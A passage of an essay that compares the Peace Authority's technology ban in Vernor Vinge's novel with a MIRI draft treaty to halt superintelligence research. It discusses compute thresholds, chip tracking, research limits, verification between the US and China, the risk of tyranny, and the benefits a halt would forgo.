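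Much in the sequel counts against this reading. Lu's two dead civilizations suggest that the same thing happens to any species that gets far enough, in which case a ban would have to last forever to make a difference. Yelén and Marta Korolev, who lead the survivors, want to rebuild civilization so that it can have a Singularity of its own. There are survivors only because bobblers had spread to ordinary people, which the Authority had tried to prevent. Even so, the Korolevs calculate that they have too few people to keep the species going unless they can add about a hundred Peacers still inside a bobble left over from the war.

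## Could a halt to AI research be enforced, and at what cost?

In September 2026, US lawmakers unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly every mental task (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

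A law in one country can't stop work in another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, possibly for decades. The full text of their draft agreement (2025) is detailed enough to compare with the Peace Authority's ban, though they don't make that comparison themselves.

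### What the draft would forbid

The draft sets compute thresholds, which limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Nobody could train a new model with more than 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run of more than 10^22 would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom could refuse. Smaller runs would need no permission. Existing models could stay in use, but no further training run on them could exceed 10^23 operations.

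These limits are low. By mid-2025 developers had trained 50 to 100 models above 10^24, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, and they chose cautious ones because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

To enforce the limits, governments would track the specialized chips that do the training. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips and move it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use would show what the chips were doing. If a member suspected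 a hidden site, the treaty's council could call an inspection, and the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even in a country that had never joined. The attacker would have to announce what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This range of penalties would make small violations much easier to punish than they were for the Peace Authority, which had few options between a threat and a bobble.

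### Chips, and how a threshold wears away

Chips have the role in the draft that energy has in the novel. Developers need thousands of them to train a leading model, and chips are easier to control than fuel because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, though China is building its own supply chain. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

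The draft's limit on computation has the same weakness that ruined the Peace Authority, whose control of energy stopped mattering once Naismith had a low-power bobbler. AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a system that needs 10^26 operations today, a hundred times the draft's limit of 10^24, could be trained within the limit in about 4.2 years (ln 100 / ln 3).

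The threefold estimate comes from data that end in 2023, and newer estimates disagree widely. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year but calls the evidence shoddy. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates about twentyfold, using models from 2023 to 2025. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives only about 2.5-fold, but it pools estimates for running models with estimates for training them, so its figure is not strictly comparable.

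| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Years until a 10^26 system fits under 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho | 10× (range 2× to 50×) | 2.0 (6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI | 20× (range 2× to 200×) | 1.5 (6.6 to 0.9) |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (range 1.5× to 7.5×) | 5.0 (11 to 2.3) |

Small clusters that nobody has to register make a halt harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about two years to perform 10^24 operations and about a week to perform 10^22. If the computation needed to train a given system kept falling tenfold a year, a system that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^22 after four years, and the owner of such a cluster could train it in about a week without telling anyone.

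A ban might itself slow this erosion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. For training runs of about 10^16 operations, ten years of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. Most of the larger figure came from a few changes that help more in larger runs, so some of the measured progress may stop when developers can no longer scale up. But Ho thinks much of the improvement came from better data, including data that existing models produce, and the draft would leave those models running.

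### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would deal with the erosion by restricting the research that causes it. Their draft covers work on more efficient training, training spread over many small sites and better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this work to supervise and which to prohibit, and members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Each country would need an agency to warn researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Developers could use only approved methods for the larger permitted training runs. If this worked, the computation needed for a dangerous system would stop falling and the threshold would remain effective. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other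 way to keep a limit on computation from failing.

The Peace Authority, too, found research the hardest thing to police. The draft would depend on informers, as the Authority did, but it offers them asylum and protection from reprisals. Governments would also still have the sales and employment records that the Authority lacked. The top of the field is small enough to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. They worry more about a handful of people trying a different approach on ordinary hardware, which is roughly the underground Kurzweil predicted in 2000.

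The draft's most outdated assumptions are about who does the research. In 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance the work towards superintelligence much, and wrote that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, if that changed. Tadepalli notes that by October 2026 AI companies were reporting that their own models had sped up their research. In 49 per cent of his simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with no additional chips or researchers. He warns against reading that figure as a probability, but it means that freezing the supply of chips might not stop progress. A treaty that left capable models in use would have to check what people asked them to do, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

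### A treaty instead of a coup

Unlike the Peace Authority, the draft's enforcer would get its power from an agreement among states. Its council would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto. They would appoint a director-general for a four-year term and could recall the appointee at any time, so the two most powerful members could restrain each other and the staff. They would also have to obey the ban, whereas the Peacers kept the bobbler. Other countries would have much less say. A state that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and could still face an attack if it built a forbidden system.

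Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defends this kind of enforcement in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). He accepts the libertarian point that all law rests on violence, but he distinguishes lawful force from unlawful violence. Unlike unlawful violence, lawful force that works well is predictable. It comes from a short list of known sources, and people who learn the rules can avoid it. He concedes that lawful force can still serve unjust laws.

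Yudkowsky argues that only lawful force could prevent superintelligence, because a ban has to work everywhere. If a chief executive resigned or a company closed, others would buy the chips and hire the researchers, so even someone with no moral objection to attacking individuals would achieve nothing by it. States would have to make clear in advance that they would use force to enforce the ban. If North Korea built an illegal data centre and diplomacy failed, he would have the great powers destroy it with conventional weapons, and he thinks North Korea would probably not respond with nuclear weapons.

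The Peace Authority fails his test, because an inventor could not know in advance what it would forbid. The draft's rule on chips does better, because anyone can count their chips and compare the total with the threshold of 16. Its rules on research are less predictable, because officials could redraw the boundaries as the field changed, and a researcher might not know whether an idea was legal until someone ruled on it.

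One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism but doubted that states reliably provide it. The reader argued that states also use force arbitrarily, and that in the English Civil War Parliament was the side that kept to the rules. This is a fair complaint about real governments, but it does not show that anyone else could better enforce a worldwide ban.

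### Could rivals check on each other?

A treaty can answer Vinge's 1993 argument about rivalry only if it lets each side verify that the other has stopped. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States to each assume that the other is hiding chips. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

Some of the checking looks feasible. At least with 2025 methods, training a large model requires much faster connections between chips than running one, so inspectors could insist on slow cables that would still let the chips run existing models. Chips that securely report their own activity might take another two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need to be physically present.

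A halt would be hardest to enforce against secret government projects. Under the draft, inspecting a suspected site requires the consensus of the council, so China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Inspectors would also have less access to sensitive military and intelligence sites. The two powers would have to rely on their own spies and satellites, and on defectors. Cold War arms treaties worked this way too, but a missile silo is easier to photograph than a training run inside a military data centre.

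Governments have at least begun to talk about restraint. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) reports that world leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence in September 2026. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fear of catastrophe that same month put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between the American and Chinese presidents. As the title suggests, the two presidents probably won't slow AI down.

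### Would a halt need a tyranny?

Two arguments about AI from 2023 resemble More's warning about coercion. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that enforcing a worldwide halt risks permanent global tyranny. Matthew Barnett argued in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* that a pause without an end date would need a worldwide police state.

The best reason to take the limits on research seriously is that the compute threshold erodes as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if algorithms keep improving, ordinary home computers will eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those computers and think it would be wrong to try. A halt lasting decades therefore depends on the limits on research. If those limits failed, governments would have to choose between abandoning the halt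 and monitoring what people do on their home computers.

The usual reply is that the world has restrained dangerous technologies before without tyranny or a police state. Yudkowsky cites nuclear weapons, which some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought only a world dictatorship could keep every country from building. Proliferation was much slower than the pessimists feared, and nobody has to take daily orders from the International Atomic Energy Agency. He adds that most people have no plans to smuggle chips and build an illegal data centre, so a law against it would barely affect them. Scher and colleagues give other precedents, including the inspection of chemical weapons plants and a 1975 conference at which biologists agreed to avoid certain genetic experiments.

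The history of nuclear weapons is good evidence that states can restrain a technology for decades without a world government, but weaker evidence that a ban on superintelligence would succeed. The treaty system survived India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea building the bomb, but Scher and colleagues think even one superintelligence would be too many. The computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability also falls threefold every year, while the uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen this way.

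Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. But they think the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because whoever built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain unrivalled power. They expect that to be a private company run by one to ten people. On this view, which is close to Porter's comparison, that company would resemble the Peace Authority, rather than the governments enforcing a halt.

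This reply is strong only if superintelligence is close and its makers could control it. If it is far off, the treaty creates a danger of abuse now to avoid a remote danger. OpenAI argues instead that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Competition does make it harder for one company to dominate, but Vinge expected the same pressure to defeat any ban.

### The benefits forgone

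The direct loss from a halt is the good that better AI would have done. OpenAI says AI is already accelerating scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for disease. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

To keep those costs down, the draft would let people go on using the AI systems they already have and would allow specialized work on drugs, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. The Peace Authority's ban on biology was much harsher. But exempting specialized medical AI would not make up for losing treatments that only a more capable general system could have found, and nobody can count those in advance.

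The loss would grow with every year of the halt. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand would weigh the loss of new medicines very differently.

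### Enforcement without a bobbler

A halt to AI research most resembles the novel's ban in its reliance on a choke point, and least resembles it in the force available for enforcement. Members of an AI treaty would have no equivalent of the bobbler, only sanctions, sabotage and ordinary weapons, and a strong state can resist all of these or respond in kind.

That might be enough against a small country without nuclear weapons, but it would not be enough against the United States or China. The draft can therefore bind its two leading members only while each prefers the halt to the race. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who understood the danger would prefer the halt, but they wrote in 2025 that neither government was yet worried enough to agree to one. Either country could end the ban by leaving, which is a protection that nobody had against the Peace Authority, but it also means the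 ban could end as soon as one of them decided it could win the race.
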